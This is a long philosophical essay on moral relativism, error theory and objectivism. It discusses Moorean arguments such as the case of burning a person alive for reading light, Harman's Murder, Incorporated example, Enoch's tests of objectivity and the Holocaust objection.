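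The relativist can answer by asking how specific the concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses courage as an example. If courage means facing difficulty for the sake of some perceived good, nearly everyone values it, but warriors and pacifists will call different acts courageous. If it means facing death in battle, they will agree about which acts are courageous, but pacifists will not value them.

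Whether all societies forbid murder depends on what the rule covers. Probably every society has some restriction on killing the people one lives with, but such a rule need not protect infants, strangers or the old. A rule against killing any innocent human being does protect them, but the Spartans did not accept it. Foot later conceded part of this reply.

Rosaldo describes how much two such rules can differ. In the late 1960s he lived with the Ilongot, a hill people of the Philippines who took human heads to rid themselves of the rage of grief. When he received a draft notice for the Vietnam War, he half expected his hosts to admire him for having a chance to kill. They were appalled and offered to hide him. In 1945 they had seen an American officer order his men into the line of fire, and they could not understand how anyone could tell his "brothers" to give up their lives. Both the Ilongot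 and the Americans restricted killing, but the Ilongot permitted headhunting, which horrified Rosaldo, and American officers routinely gave an order that horrified the Ilongot. Rosaldo still thinks headhunting is wrong, though he says it no longer horrifies him as it once did.

### From agreement to truth

Suppose further research showed that every society forbids exactly the same killings. Rachels offers an explanation of why societies would agree on a rule of this kind. If people could kill one another freely, nobody would be safe, and everyone would have to avoid other people as far as possible. People would retreat into small groups they trusted and forbid killing within them. Any society that lasts must therefore have some rule against killing.

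A relativist can accept all of this. Rachels explains the rule against murder by what groups need to last, and his explanation would be just as good if no moral judgment were true for everyone. The explanation also fits what Westermarck found about strangers, since a group can last for centuries while its members kill outsiders.

Kluckhohn warned that a universal "may not be facilely transmuted into an absolute", and he thought philosophers were right to ask why anyone should accept an obligation that nearly everyone has accepted. But because cultures vary so much in most other respects, he placed the burden of proof on those who deny that the universals rest on "intrinsic necessity or appropriateness". That is reasonable if the relativist thinks the agreement is a coincidence, but a relativist who accepts Rachels's explanation does not think it is.

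Pojman, who argues against relativism, points out that even if all existing cultures condemned an act, we could imagine a culture that did not and be unable to criticise it. An objectivist has to show that the people of the imagined culture would be mistaken, and a survey of existing cultures cannot show that.

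## Burning a person alive for light to read by: a clear case used as a premise

An objectivist can start from a single act instead of surveying what societies forbid. Suppose a man wants to read after dark, has no lamp, and burns another person alive for the light. This description is neutral because it gives what he did and why without using "murder" or any other word that condemns him. If the objectivist adds that the act is wrong, hardly anyone will disagree or argue about exceptions, the way people do about intentional killing in general.

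The example comes from Sampson, in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*. Sampson uses it against error theorists, who hold that nothing is wrong:

1. If error theory is true, it is not wrong to burn someone alive for the reading light.
2. It is wrong to burn someone alive for the reading light.
3. So error theory is false.

Sampson's own version adds that if the burning is wrong, there is at least one moral truth. Error theorists deny that there are any. The argument is valid, and error theorists accept its first premise, which only states what their view implies, so they have to reject the second, that the burning is wrong. Like Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, Sampson claims only that the act is pro tanto wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would call this a conceptual truth, but Sampson needs it only to be more credible than the premises philosophers use to argue for error theory.

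Philosophers call this a Moorean argument, after G. E. Moore. Someone who gives a Moorean argument rejects a surprising theory because it conflicts with a claim more credible than the theory's premises.

### Moore's hands and Bambrough's child

In 1939 Moore argued that objects exist outside our minds by holding up one hand, saying "Here is one hand", and doing the same with the other. His reasoning is easier to see in his reply to Bertrand Russell, who held that Moore did not know for certain that the thing in front of him was a pencil. Moore found four assumptions in Russell's argument and answered that he was more certain of knowing that it was a pencil than of any one of them, let alone all four. He did not say which assumption was false. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, points out that this is unusual, because people normally answer an argument by finding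 the faulty premise and explaining what is wrong with it.

Moore believed in objective moral facts but never defended them this way, though other philosophers did or came close. *Ethical Mooreanism* (Fuqua 2021) traces the idea to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who counted some moral truths among the self-evident principles of common sense. A. C. Ewing complained in 1947 that philosophers deny things we ordinarily know because of arguments that are hardly as certain.

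The British philosopher Renford Bambrough turned the idea into a proof. He published it in 1969 as *A Proof of the Objectivity of Morals* and gave it again in *Moral Scepticism and Moral Knowledge* (1979). In the later version, which Fuqua quotes, a child is about to have an operation that would be painful without an anaesthetic. Bambrough argues that we know the child should have the anaesthetic, and therefore "we know at least one moral proposition to be true".

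Bambrough mainly argued that philosophers who accept Moore's proof but reject his own need to explain why, since ordinary people are as sure that a child should be given an anaesthetic before painful surgery as they are that they have hands. This argument doesn't work against someone who thinks Moore's proof also fails, as many philosophers do.

### The charge of begging the question

To an error theorist, the Moorean argument can look like a refusal to argue. The error theorist has given reasons for thinking that nothing is wrong, and the Moorean replies that something is. The premise about the burning differs from the conclusion, since a person could reject error theory without having thought about this act. But a person who doubts that anything is wrong will doubt that the burning is wrong, and so seems to have no more reason to grant the premise than the bank manager has to trust the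 applicant's word about Mrs. Smith. Error theorists have also already considered judgments of this kind and concluded that they are all false, so repeating one does not show where their reasoning failed.

Scarfone's *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments* collects some severe criticisms of the Moorean method. Laurence BonJour objects that Mooreans conclusively rule out even weak forms of scepticism before inquiry has begun, which he calls "both question-begging and dogmatic". Richard Joyce, an error theorist, thinks it would be better to accept radical scepticism than a "shamefully missing-the-point methodology" that abandons the anti-dogmatic tradition philosophers have followed since Descartes.

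The complaint about dogmatism matters because anyone with a firm conviction can argue this way. McPherson imagines a believer in astrology so confident that no new information would change his mind. When shown evidence against horoscopes, he can say that he is more certain of astrology than of any premise his critics use. If the Moorean cannot answer him, the Moorean's method can be used to defend false convictions as well as true ones.

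Another version of the charge concerns which belief must be justified first. *The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright 2007) defends what Wright calls the "conservative" diagnosis of Moore's proof. On the conservative view, as Fuqua explains it, seeing my hands gives me reason to believe that I have hands only if I have independent reason to think that I am not the victim of some elaborate deception. I would then need a reason to trust my senses before the proof could begin, so the proof could not supply one. An error theorist can likewise say that our horror at the burning is evidence that it is wrong only if we already have reason to think that there are moral facts for horror to detect.

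### Comparing credibility

Sampson answers with a parallel from Zeno of Elea, who argued that nothing moves, because whatever moves must complete infinitely many tasks, such as crossing infinitely many stretches of space, and nothing can complete infinitely many tasks. Sampson admits to not knowing exactly where this argument goes wrong, but still believes that cars move. Many people would now answer Zeno with the mathematics of infinite series, but nobody thinks the Greeks should have doubted motion until someone worked that out. It was always more likely that one of Zeno's abstract premises was false than that nothing had ever moved.

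According to Sampson, someone who gives a Moorean argument is inviting the listener to make a comparison of this kind. Every argument, the error theorist's as well as the Moorean's, has to start from some premise that no further argument supports. The listener should judge which set of starting points is more credible. Neither side gets an advantage by speaking first, and Sampson concludes, "There is therefore no question to be begged".

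Sampson makes the comparison with the arguments of two recent error theorists. Jonas Olson argues that moral facts would give people reasons to act that do not depend on anyone's desires or on the rules of any institution, and that such reasons are too strange to exist. He offers no argument for their strangeness, which he calls "metaphysical bedrock". Bart Streumer argues that properties such as wrongness would have to be identical to descriptive properties but cannot be, so there are no such properties. His argument requires that two predicates ascribe the same property whenever they necessarily apply to the same things. Critics object that "triangular" and "three-sided" necessarily apply to the same figures, yet having three angles and having three sides seem to be different properties. Philosophers disagree about these claims, whereas almost everyone accepts that it is wrong to burn a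 person for light. Sampson concludes that the comparison strongly favors the Moorean.

Sampson can also answer the astrologer. The comparison is about how confident a person ought to be in a claim, and the astrologer is far more confident than the evidence allows.

This reply rebuts the simple form of the charge. If it begs the question to assume that the burning is wrong and infer that error theory is false, it seems equally question-begging to assume that certain reasons are too strange to exist and infer that the burning is not wrong, at least when the listener is sure that it is wrong. But the reply shifts the dispute to whether the premise about the burning is as credible as almost everyone thinks, and error theorists say it is not.

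### Justifying a belief and persuading a doubter

Some arguments can give a person good reason to believe something without convincing anyone who doubts it. Pryor applies this distinction to Moore's proof of the external world in *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore ?*, the French translation of a 2004 article. Pryor holds that Moore can become more justified in believing in the external world by reasoning as he does. The proof's weakness is dialectical, meaning that it will not persuade a sceptic.

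The sceptic's own beliefs explain why. Suppose you look through a window, see rain, and conclude that it is raining. Your friend sees the same thing but believes that the window is a television screen. Even if that belief is silly, your friend would be unreasonable to draw your conclusion while still holding it. *Scepticism as Resistance to Evidence* attributes this kind of explanation to Pryor, on which it would be a fault in people with sceptical beliefs to trust their experience, even if it does in fact support what it seems to show.

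Pryor's account concerns perception, so it helps the moral argument only if moral intuitions can support beliefs as perception does. If they can, people who have never doubted that the burning is wrong may rely on that belief when they first hear of error theory, although they should not expect to persuade an error theorist. Wright would reply that they first need independent reason to trust the intuition. Fuqua thinks that a Moorean could accept even this requirement, provided that our evidence as a whole favours common sense over the sceptic's premises.

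The comparison with the bank manager is also unfair. The manager knows nothing about Mrs. Smith, whereas every error theorist Sampson has met agrees that it is at first exceedingly plausible that torture and murder are wrong, and rejects the judgment because other considerations seem weightier. Error theorists therefore have some reason to grant the premise, though they think they have better reason to deny it. So the argument may be weak, but it does not beg the question.

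### McPherson's five indicators

McPherson offers a way to judge credibility without simply asking people how sure they are. Suppose two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers. If both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can reasonably accept that person's figure without finding the mistake. Their knowledge of who is reliable is indirect evidence about the sum. McPherson thinks that Moore's proof draws whatever strength it has from indirect evidence of this kind, and lists five indicators of how well supported a claim is. Applying them to Moore's premise and to a clear moral case gives these results:

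| Indicator | "I have hands" | "Torturing innocent children just for fun is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the claim | Very high | Very high |
| Support for the rival theory outside philosophy | Hardly any | Some |
| Beliefs one must give up if the rival theory is true | Nearly all beliefs about the world | Moral beliefs and beliefs about morality |
| Conflict between the rival theory and trusted methods, such as perception and science | Severe | Slight |
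| Credible explanations of why people would believe the claim even if it were false | None of any weight | Many |

The two claims are equal only in how confident we are of them, which McPherson treats as useful but fallible evidence. For the second indicator, the rival theories are scepticism about the external world and error theory. Hardly any non-philosophers doubt that the world exists, apart from a few mystics and, McPherson suggests, adolescents obsessed with *The Matrix*. But ethics teachers regularly meet students who think that morality is an illusion and that people who think clearly can see this.

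McPherson's second worry about agreement is that it may be an accident. Almost everyone condemns torturing children for fun, but people disagree about many other moral questions. If ten thermometers in one room gave different readings all day and happened to match at noon, the match would give us little reason to trust the noon reading.

Moral agreement follows a pattern. People agree that it is wrong to hurt the innocent for a trivial gain, and disagree mainly where there are serious considerations on both sides. Fuqua lists many moral claims that almost everybody accepts, such as that parents should normally care for their children and that it is wrong to kill a whole people for recreation. The Roman historian Tacitus reports that when Nero burned Christians alive to light the night, even Romans who thought the victims deserved punishment pitied them. Similarly, pupils who get different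 answers in long division still agree that two and two make four, and nobody thinks that agreement is an accident.

The agreement probably has a cause, but the cause may have nothing to do with moral truth. J. L. Mackie, who gave error theory its modern form in 1977, explained moral disagreement by the different ways of life people take part in. McPherson suggests that Mackie could explain agreement by the overlap between those ways of life. For example, every community has some use for a rule against tormenting children.

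The next two indicators concern how much we would have to give up if we accepted the rival theory. Someone who believed there was no external world would have to give up nearly every factual belief, including the belief that there was slavery in the American South, and with it the belief that this slavery was wrong. An error theorist can keep all the historical beliefs and give up only the moral judgment. Fuqua replies that some error theorists want people to stop using moral language altogether, and that moral beliefs guide how we punish, praise and live. That is true, but McPherson grants that the change would be large and claims only that scepticism about the external world would require a larger one.

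Fuqua has a better reply on trusted methods. The discovery that nothing is morally wrong would not itself undermine perception, induction or physics, but the arguments that led to it might. If we should distrust moral beliefs because evolution shaped them, we may also have to distrust the abilities we use in mathematics and science. The threat to science therefore depends on the error theory. A theory that rejects only morality threatens science less than Olson's, which denies that there are irreducible reasons of any kind, or Streumer's, which denies that there are any normative properties.

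McPherson regards the last indicator as the most serious. A debunking explanation accounts for a belief in a way that gives us reason to stop trusting it. Philosophers have imagined evil demons who might deceive us about our hands, but nobody has any specific evidence for one. Psychologists and philosophers have, however, offered a variety of debunking explanations for moral beliefs, each with some support. Experimenters have found that inducing disgust affects people's moral judgments. People adjust their values to excuse what they want to do, and powerful groups have an interest in what everyone else thinks is right. Gilbert Harman, for example, suggested that we condemn harming people more strongly than failing to help them because the rich, who had little to gain from a duty to help, bargained tacitly with the poor. Fuqua objects that these explanations prove nothing unless they succeed.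 McPherson does not claim that they succeed, only that a belief is less secure when there are several credible explanations for it other than its being true.

To find out how low a premise can score and still support its conclusion, McPherson looks at other arguments of the same form. When physicists first reported that a brick is mostly empty space, someone could have rapped on a brick and claimed to have refuted physics. That argument fails, although people were very confident that bricks are solid. McPherson also considers philosophers who believe that only partless particles exist. Pointing at a table seems too quick a reply to them, because they can agree that there are particles arranged in the shape of a table. McPherson thinks the moral argument resembles the one about the table. In both, the challenge is broad but does not threaten the methods we trust, and our confidence is easy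 to explain. Some readers think pointing at the table is a good reply, and McPherson concedes that the moral argument would then look better too.

The table example raises a different doubt about the burning. We may be sure that there is a table rather than nothing at all, and mistake this for certainty that there is a table over and above the particles. Similarly, McPherson is sometimes tempted to think we are certain only that torturing children is wrong rather than acceptable, or that if anything is wrong, this is. An error theorist can accept that conditional claim, as Evers and Streumer replied to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau.

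McPherson's scoring seems right in most places, and it shows that Bambrough was too quick to treat the two proofs as equals. It does not show that error theory is true. McPherson finds attractive objections to the usual arguments for error theory, and allows that a Moorean argument may be enough to defeat the weaker of those arguments.

### Presumption and reply

Scarfone accepts the Moorean argument against Zeno but rejects the one against error theory, based on a distinction between two kinds of support. A claim has presumptive support when it appears true and nothing yet counts against it. It has dialogical support when it remains justified in the face of objections that people have actually made. Presumptive support can't answer those objections, just as a defence lawyer can rely on the presumption of innocence at the start of a trial but can't answer the prosecution's evidence by mentioning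 it again.

The claim that some things are wrong starts with presumptive support, because some things certainly appear to be wrong. When Mooreans repeat it in reply to error theorists, it needs dialogical support, and Scarfone thinks they have not provided any. Zeno's opponents did not need such support, because Zeno never explained why things would seem to move if nothing did. Error theorists do explain why things seem wrong. Mackie thought that we project our feelings onto the world. We feel disgust at an insect and come to think of disgustingness as a quality of the insect, and in the same way we disapprove of an act and come to think of wrongness as a quality of the act.

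Scarfone is right that an opponent who can explain our mistake is harder to dismiss, but the explanation also has to be credible. Suppose Zeno had added that motion is an illusion, like the movement that a series of still pictures produces on a cinema screen. He would then have explained our error, but few people would feel that they needed a new reason to believe in motion. Scarfone allows for this, holding that a person may go on believing what appears true if there is no reason to suspect that the rival theory is correct. The Moorean can therefore meet the demand by showing that the debunking explanations are weak, as Sampson tries to do.

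### Debunking the confidence

Olson's debunking explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection favoured people who returned favours, kept agreements, looked after their kin and punished wrongdoers. People are sometimes tempted to act otherwise, and moral talk developed to enforce these behaviours. Most of us are also distressed when we see others suffer, which leads us to believe that harming the innocent is wrong. On this account, we would be just as sure that the burning is wrong even if there were no moral facts.

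Sampson replies that philosophers have reached a stalemate about such explanations. Those who think that moral beliefs can be accurate despite their evolutionary origin usually assume a moral claim, such as that pain is bad, and argue that evolution pushed us toward roughly correct moral beliefs by giving us an aversion to pain. Critics object that this begs the question, because one may not assume any moral claim when the reliability of moral claims is in doubt. Again it is unclear which side has the burden of proof. Sampson infers that an explanation resting on such a disputed point cannot outweigh the premise about the burning, which is far more plausible to begin with.

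This is persuasive only in part, because Olson denies that the premise ever deserved its initial credibility. Sampson could make a stronger point, which is that a successful debunking explanation would remove our reason to believe that the burning is wrong without showing that it isn't wrong. To get from doubt to error theory, Olson still needs the argument that certain reasons are too strange to exist.

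Sampson attacks that argument with a nonmoral premise. If I vividly remember having toast for breakfast, that is a reason to believe I did. This reason also holds whatever I want, so if it exists, reasons of this kind are not too strange to exist. Olson's evolutionary explanation does not obviously cover it, since people are seldom tempted to believe what they know their evidence contradicts, and a community would have little need to enforce a rule against doing so. The example does not work, however, against an error theorist who accepts reasons for belief and rejects only morality.

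Streumer explains our confidence differently. He argues that nobody can believe an error theory about all normative judgments, including judgments about reasons. Anyone who believed it would have to believe that there is no reason to believe it, and we cannot believe something while thinking there is no reason to. On his view, the wrongness of the burning seems more credible than the theory only because we cannot believe the theory. Sampson answers that this would explain why we do not believe the theory, but not why we are so sure about the burning. A person who could not believe the theory might still suspend judgment about whether the burning is wrong, and almost nobody does. This reply seems correct, so Streumer needs another explanation of our confidence.

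A more familiar suspicion is that people believe in right and wrong because the alternative is upsetting. Michael Huemer points out that error theory can be comforting too. It may appeal to people who dislike anything that resembles religion, enjoy overturning cherished beliefs, or would be relieved to learn that they need not give their money away.

### Recent exchanges

In 2023 Christopher Cowie argued that error theorists should not be singled out for denying that the Holocaust was wrong, because every theory of morality has consequences that clash with firm moral convictions. His evidence included trolley problems. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. Cowie argued that any principle that fits both judgments treats some trivial distinction as morally important.

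Samuel Kahn replied in *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory* (2025) that the two kinds of clash differ greatly in weight. Ordinary people have firm views about the Holocaust but few or none about the technical distinctions philosophers use to solve trolley problems. This seems right, and it helps the Moorean, because the error theorist's rivals then do not face equally clear cases against them. Kahn takes no position on whether error theory's clash with these firm views is enough to refute it.

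Joyce has restated the case for error theory in *Morality: From Error to Fiction*. *How to Argue for the Error Theory* (2025) notes that the book relies on several different arguments. This could change the comparison that Sampson recommends, because a single long argument fails if any of its premises is false, while only one of several independent arguments has to succeed. One of Joyce's arguments also attacks the Moorean premise directly by claiming that moral intuitions are unreliable and cannot justify moral beliefs. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, finds Joyce's reasons for this unconvincing and rejects his other arguments, including one that assumes that all facts are physical.

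### Why the argument does not yet touch relativism

Even if the Moorean argument succeeds, it shows only that there is at least one moral truth. Fuqua, who is inclined to think that moral truths do not depend on human attitudes, says that a Moorean premise cannot establish this and that objectivists must defend it on other grounds. Fuqua considers the argument compatible with most theories that leave room for moral knowledge. The main exception is the crude view that people who call an act wrong are merely reporting their own disapproval.

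Bambrough called his paper a proof that morals are objective, but his argument about the child proves less than that. A relativist can agree that the child should have the anaesthetic and that burning a person for light is wrong, holding that both claims are true relative to some standard. A relativist can also join Sampson in rejecting error theory. To use the burning against relativism, an objectivist needs the independence claim, that the act would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. That is a different premise, and its credibility must be compared separately with the reasons for relativism.

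## The hired killer of Murder, Incorporated: what a relativist says of a clear case

A relativist can agree that burning a person for light is wrong, but has to explain how that judgment applies to someone who sees nothing wrong with it. Harman (2015), in *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish translation of a 1975 article, imagines such a person, a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated. The man's elders taught him from childhood to honour the members of the "family" and to feel only contempt for everyone else. His assignment is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we told him that he shouldn't, our arguments would only amuse him. The only reason we could give him not to do it would be some practical difficulty, such as the risk of getting caught.

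The killing of Ortcutt is a clear case. Yet Gilbert Harman, a prominent defender of relativism, thinks it "a misuse of language" to say that the employee ought to spare Ortcutt, or that it would be wrong of him to kill Ortcutt. Harman does not intend this as an excuse for the killer, though it sounds like one.

### Which condemnations Harman withholds

Harman presents relativism as a thesis about the logical form of certain judgments. A dog can be large compared with chihuahuas and small compared with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply large. Harman argues that, in the same way, the judgment that it was wrong of someone to do something makes sense only in relation to an agreement. People have such an agreement, which can be tacit, if each intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others also intend to.

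The thesis covers only what Harman calls inner judgments, such as "He ought not to have done it" and "It was wrong of him". A speaker who makes an inner judgment implies that the agent has reasons to act in a certain way, and that the speaker and the audience endorse those reasons. Harman assumes that a person's reasons come from their own goals, desires and intentions. The employee has no desire or intention that counts against killing outsiders, so an inner judgment about him falsely implies that he had a reason not to kill them.

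Harman withholds only these judgments. We can still say that the employee is a criminal and an enemy of peaceful citizens, that the police should hunt him down, and that it is terrible that such people go around killing. We can even say that his action was wrong, because this judgment evaluates the action, whereas "It was wrong of him" describes a relation between the action and the man.

Harman finds the same pattern in what people say about Hitler. It sounds natural to call Hitler evil, or to say that what he did was wrong, but "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak. Harman denies that the size of the crime explains this, since Stalin also killed millions. Someone who believes that Stalin dreaded the deaths but went ahead to prevent an even greater disaster could naturally add that it was still wrong of Stalin. According to Harman, the difference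 is that this imagined Stalin responds to moral considerations and Hitler did not.

So an objectivist who says the killing of Ortcutt was wrong does not contradict anything in Harman's article. Harman also declines to say whether some moralities are objectively better than others.

Harman's view is doubtful even for inner judgments. Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, agrees that some subjects are unfit for them. It is senseless to tell a station wagon that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian, or to reproach a man whose brain damage prevents him from understanding that he has frightened a child. But the employee of Murder, Incorporated would understand and agree if somebody said to him, "Your job is to kill Ortcutt, so you ought to get it over with." If it makes sense to say "You ought to kill Ortcutt" to him, it also makes sense to deny it.

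Lomasky thinks it sounds odd to reproach the killer because there is no point in doing so. The oddness disappears if we talk about the killer to someone else. Suppose a friend of yours hates murder but also believes that people must always keep their promises, and so wonders whether the killer should honour his contract to kill Ortcutt. You could sensibly tell your friend that the killer ought not to do it.

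Harman could reply that "You ought to kill Ortcutt" refers to the gang's agreement. People sometimes invoke a morality they don't share, as when someone says, "As a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek, but I suggest you hit back." Lomasky rejects a similar reply because Harman offered the oddness of certain sentences as evidence for the theory, so he cannot use the theory to dismiss sentences that don't fit it. That seems right. Harman's argument then depends on the assumption that people have moral reasons only if those reasons come from their own desires or intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this assumption is controversial and some relativists reject it. A relativist who rejects it can say, without sounding odd, that it was wrong of the employee to kill Ortcutt.

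### How other relativists judge the killer

An appraiser relativist judges the killer by our standards, which forbid anyone to kill a man for pay. "It was wrong of him" is therefore true relative to those standards, however much the judgment amuses the killer.

Agent relativists have more difficulty, because they must first decide which standards are his. In *Relativism*, Kagan imagines an American who is also a Hindu and a member of the Mob, groups with different codes. He leaves open whether the relevant code is that of the largest group, the smallest, or the one the person identifies with most. The employee acted wrongly if he counts as a member of the wider society, but his act was permitted if only the "family" counts.

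Kagan also suggests that some groups might be the wrong sort to have a moral code that binds anyone. An agent relativist would welcome that, but would need a reason to exclude the gang other than a moral objection to gangs. Excluding gangs also does not address the societies Westermarck described, which praised the killing of strangers.

Because relativists of these two kinds give different answers, an objection to one is often no objection to the other. *A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* shows that neither view entails the other. People could hold several incompatible moral theories, none of which makes the rightness of an act depend on whether the agent could care about the victim. Each theory could then be true relative to the people who hold it, as appraiser relativists believe, while a version of agent relativism based on what agents can care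 about would be false. Conversely, if it is simply a fact that nobody acts wrongly in harming people they can't be brought to care about, that kind of agent relativism is true and anyone who thinks otherwise is mistaken.

Suppose, then, that the employee shoots Ortcutt, and that the only standards he accepts, his group's, permit it. The five positions treat three sentences about the shooting as follows:

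| Position | "It was wrong" | "It was wrong by his group's standards" | "It would be wrong even if everyone approved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent relativism | False, because his own standards permit it | False | False |
| Appraiser relativism | True by our standards, false by the gang's | False | False if "wrong" follows the standards people would then have; true if it keeps to our actual standards |
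| Error theory | False | False | False |
| Expressivism | Voices condemnation of the killing | False | Voices condemnation that extends to the imagined case |
| Objectivism | True for everyone | False | True for everyone |

Everyone agrees on the middle sentence because it only reports what the gang's code contains. Even an error theorist can say what a code forbids, just as an atheist can say what the Pope forbids. Objectivists and appraiser relativists can both sincerely assert the first sentence, so it does not separate them. An objectivist who wants to disagree with most relativists therefore has to assert the third sentence, the independence claim.

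### What the independence claim adds

On the simplest form of relativism, an act is wrong only if the prevailing code forbids it. If everyone came to approve of killing bank managers for pay, the code would permit it, so it would not be wrong. *The Myth of Moral Relativism* (2021) treats a similar consequence as a refutation, namely that human sacrifice would be good if a consensus formed that it was.

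Most relativists can say more than that, because a society can misunderstand its own code. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes what people think their code requires from what its fundamental standards imply, and a relativist can hold that the fundamental standards are what matter. If a society's deepest principles forbid harming people for gain, and its members approve of contract killing only because they have never thought it through, a relativist can say that all of them are wrong. To rule out this reply, the objectivist has to imagine people whose fundamental standards also permit the killing.

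Some relativists place limits on moral standards. In *Making An Effort To Understand*, Wong describes morality as a cultural invention that helps people cooperate and order their conflicting motives. Wong holds that there is more than one true morality, because people can cooperate in different ways, but that a set of norms can fail to serve these purposes. On this view, a code that let neighbours kill each other at will would be defective even if everyone liked it. It is harder to fault Ortcutt's code in this way, because a gang can cooperate very well while it kills outsiders.

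A relativist can also accept the independence claim itself, by tying the word "wrong" to our actual standards. Just as we can give the 1950 price of a loaf in today's money, a relativist can imagine a world in which everyone admires contract killers and still judge their killings by the standards we have now. By those standards the killings are wrong, so it is true that they would be wrong even if everyone approved.

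In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman mentions the related idea that a relativist could introduce a "projectivist" vocabulary to assess other people's claims by the relativist's own moral framework. This vocabulary would not itself be relative. With it, Harman could say that the gang's claim that the killing was permissible is false.

An objectivist will reply that this makes the right sentence true for the wrong reason. Suppose the gang took over the world and everybody adopted its standards. These people could fix "wrong" to their own standards and say that killing bank managers would be permissible even if everyone condemned it. Their sentence would be true by their standards, just as ours is by ours. The objectivist believes that they would be mistaken and we would not. Anyone who wants the independence claim to exclude every form of relativism must therefore add that people who approved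 of the killing would be mistaken in some way beyond departing from our standards.

Tying the meaning of "wrong" to the speaker's standards creates another problem. *A 'Parallel Arguments' Response* takes an example from Robert Streiffer. Smith says that stealing money is immoral, and Jones answers, "That's true: stealing money is immoral." We naturally take Jones to be repeating what Smith said. But if each of them means "immoral by my own standards", Jones endorses a claim about Smith's standards and then makes a claim about his own. Relativists can avoid this problem with the reply Tersman describes, on which Smith and Jones state the same proposition.

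Expressivists give a different account of the independence claim. According to Simon Blackburn, a person who says that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone enjoyed it is taking a moral stand about that imagined situation. We condemn killing for pay because of what it does to the victim, and the victim would still die if everyone approved, so our condemnation covers that case too. On this reading, people can sincerely assert the independence claim without believing in any moral fact independent of human attitudes.

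An objectivist may feel that this explains why we say the killing would still be wrong but doesn't show that it would be. Blackburn would answer that asking whether it would really be wrong repeats the moral question, which he has already answered. The two sides are then hard to tell apart by what they say about Ortcutt. They disagree about what we are doing when we call the killing wrong.

### Enoch's tests

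In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, David Enoch uses the independence claim to test how people already think. He begins with two nonmoral facts. Top hats are out of fashion, but they would not be if we all wore them and thought they looked good. Smoking causes cancer, and it would still do so if we all thought it harmless. Enoch then asks whether discrimination against women would still be wrong if everyone were in favour of it, and answers that it clearly would. In this respect, the wrongness of discrimination is more like the danger of smoking than the fashion for hats.

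Enoch also borrows a joke from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because he applies his actual dislike to a situation in which he wouldn't have it. Suppose someone says instead, "I'm glad I didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because I would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong." Nobody laughs, and Enoch takes this as a sign that we don't think the wrongness of slavery depends on our reactions.

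The joke causes trouble for relativists who fix "wrong" to our actual standards, since the child does the same with "yucky". They need to explain why it is reasonable to hold our moral standards fixed but silly to hold our tastes fixed. They can point out that we care about the two differently. Most people would not mind coming to like spinach, but they would be horrified to learn they would become indifferent to slavery. This explains why one remark is funny and the other isn't, without requiring moral facts independent of our attitudes. But an objectivist will say we are horrified because we think we would be losing sight of something true.

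Enoch holds that the tests show at most that people intend their moral claims to be objective, not that morality is objective. Many religious people would likewise say that the doctrines of their faith would still be true if everyone stopped believing them, but this shows only that they intend the doctrines as claims about something independent of themselves. The tests count against relativists who claim to describe what people ordinarily mean, but error theorists can accept the results and add that there are no objective moral facts. Enoch's final claim is only that objectivism is "the view to beat".

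### The Holocaust objection

The most familiar use of the independence claim is the objection that relativism must be false because the Holocaust was obviously and objectively wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that people usually make this objection in a tone of outrage, and more often outside philosophy than within it.

Much of the outrage is misplaced. An appraiser relativist says that the Holocaust was wrong, and Harman objects to saying that it was "wrong of Hitler" because the phrase sounds too mild. *The Myth of Moral Relativism* makes a similar error when it argues that cultural relativists cannot condemn Roman gladiator fights. An appraiser relativist can condemn them by present standards. The agent relativist is in a worse position only to the extent that the perpetrators' own fundamental standards permitted what they did.

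The objection therefore depends on the word "objectively", and relativists answer that anyone who uses the word has assumed the point at issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia's June 2026 revision says that "in one sense they are right". The premise that the Holocaust was objectively wrong already contains the claim that some moral judgment is true for everyone. Someone who doubts that claim has no reason to grant the premise, at least if the objectivist offers nothing more.

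The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the objection may rest on a comparison of credibility, since we may have more reason to accept that the Holocaust was objectively wrong than to accept any argument for relativism. This is the Moorean argument again, and it is a fair way to argue, but its premise is stronger than the one about the burning and also less certain. Suppose the Nazis had won the war and persuaded the whole world that the murder of the Jews was right. Almost everyone is sure that the murders would still have been wrong, including expressivists and relativists who judge that world by our standards. The objectivist needs us to be just as sure that the persuaded world would have been mistaken in a way that does not depend on anyone's standards. This is a claim about the nature of moral truth. It is plausible, and many people find it compelling when they consider it separately, but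 few people have ever done so.

The arguments for relativism are not very strong either. They usually start from the extent of moral disagreement and need several disputed steps to reach their conclusion, so an objectivist who finds the stronger premise compelling may reasonably keep it. But the objectivist can't claim that anyone who rejects that premise is denying that the Holocaust was wrong.

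### Two questions in one

In *Both moral realism and relativism are wrong*, Melis Erdur describes how objectivists usually argue. They name an atrocity, often torturing babies for fun, and ask whether it is wrong. Then they ask whether it would still be wrong if society thought it was great. When the listener agrees, they conclude that some things are wrong independently of what anyone thinks.

Lance Bush studies how ordinary people think about metaethics and has discussed problems with this research on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He objects to questions of this kind because of a problem he calls normative entanglement. The second question combines a moral claim, that torturing babies is wrong, with a metaethical claim, that its wrongness doesn't depend on anybody's standards. A relativist who answers "no" means to reject only the metaethical claim, but sounds like someone who would let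 people torture babies if enough of them enjoyed it. Most people will say "yes" to avoid sounding like that, so their answer is poor evidence that they accept the metaethical claim.

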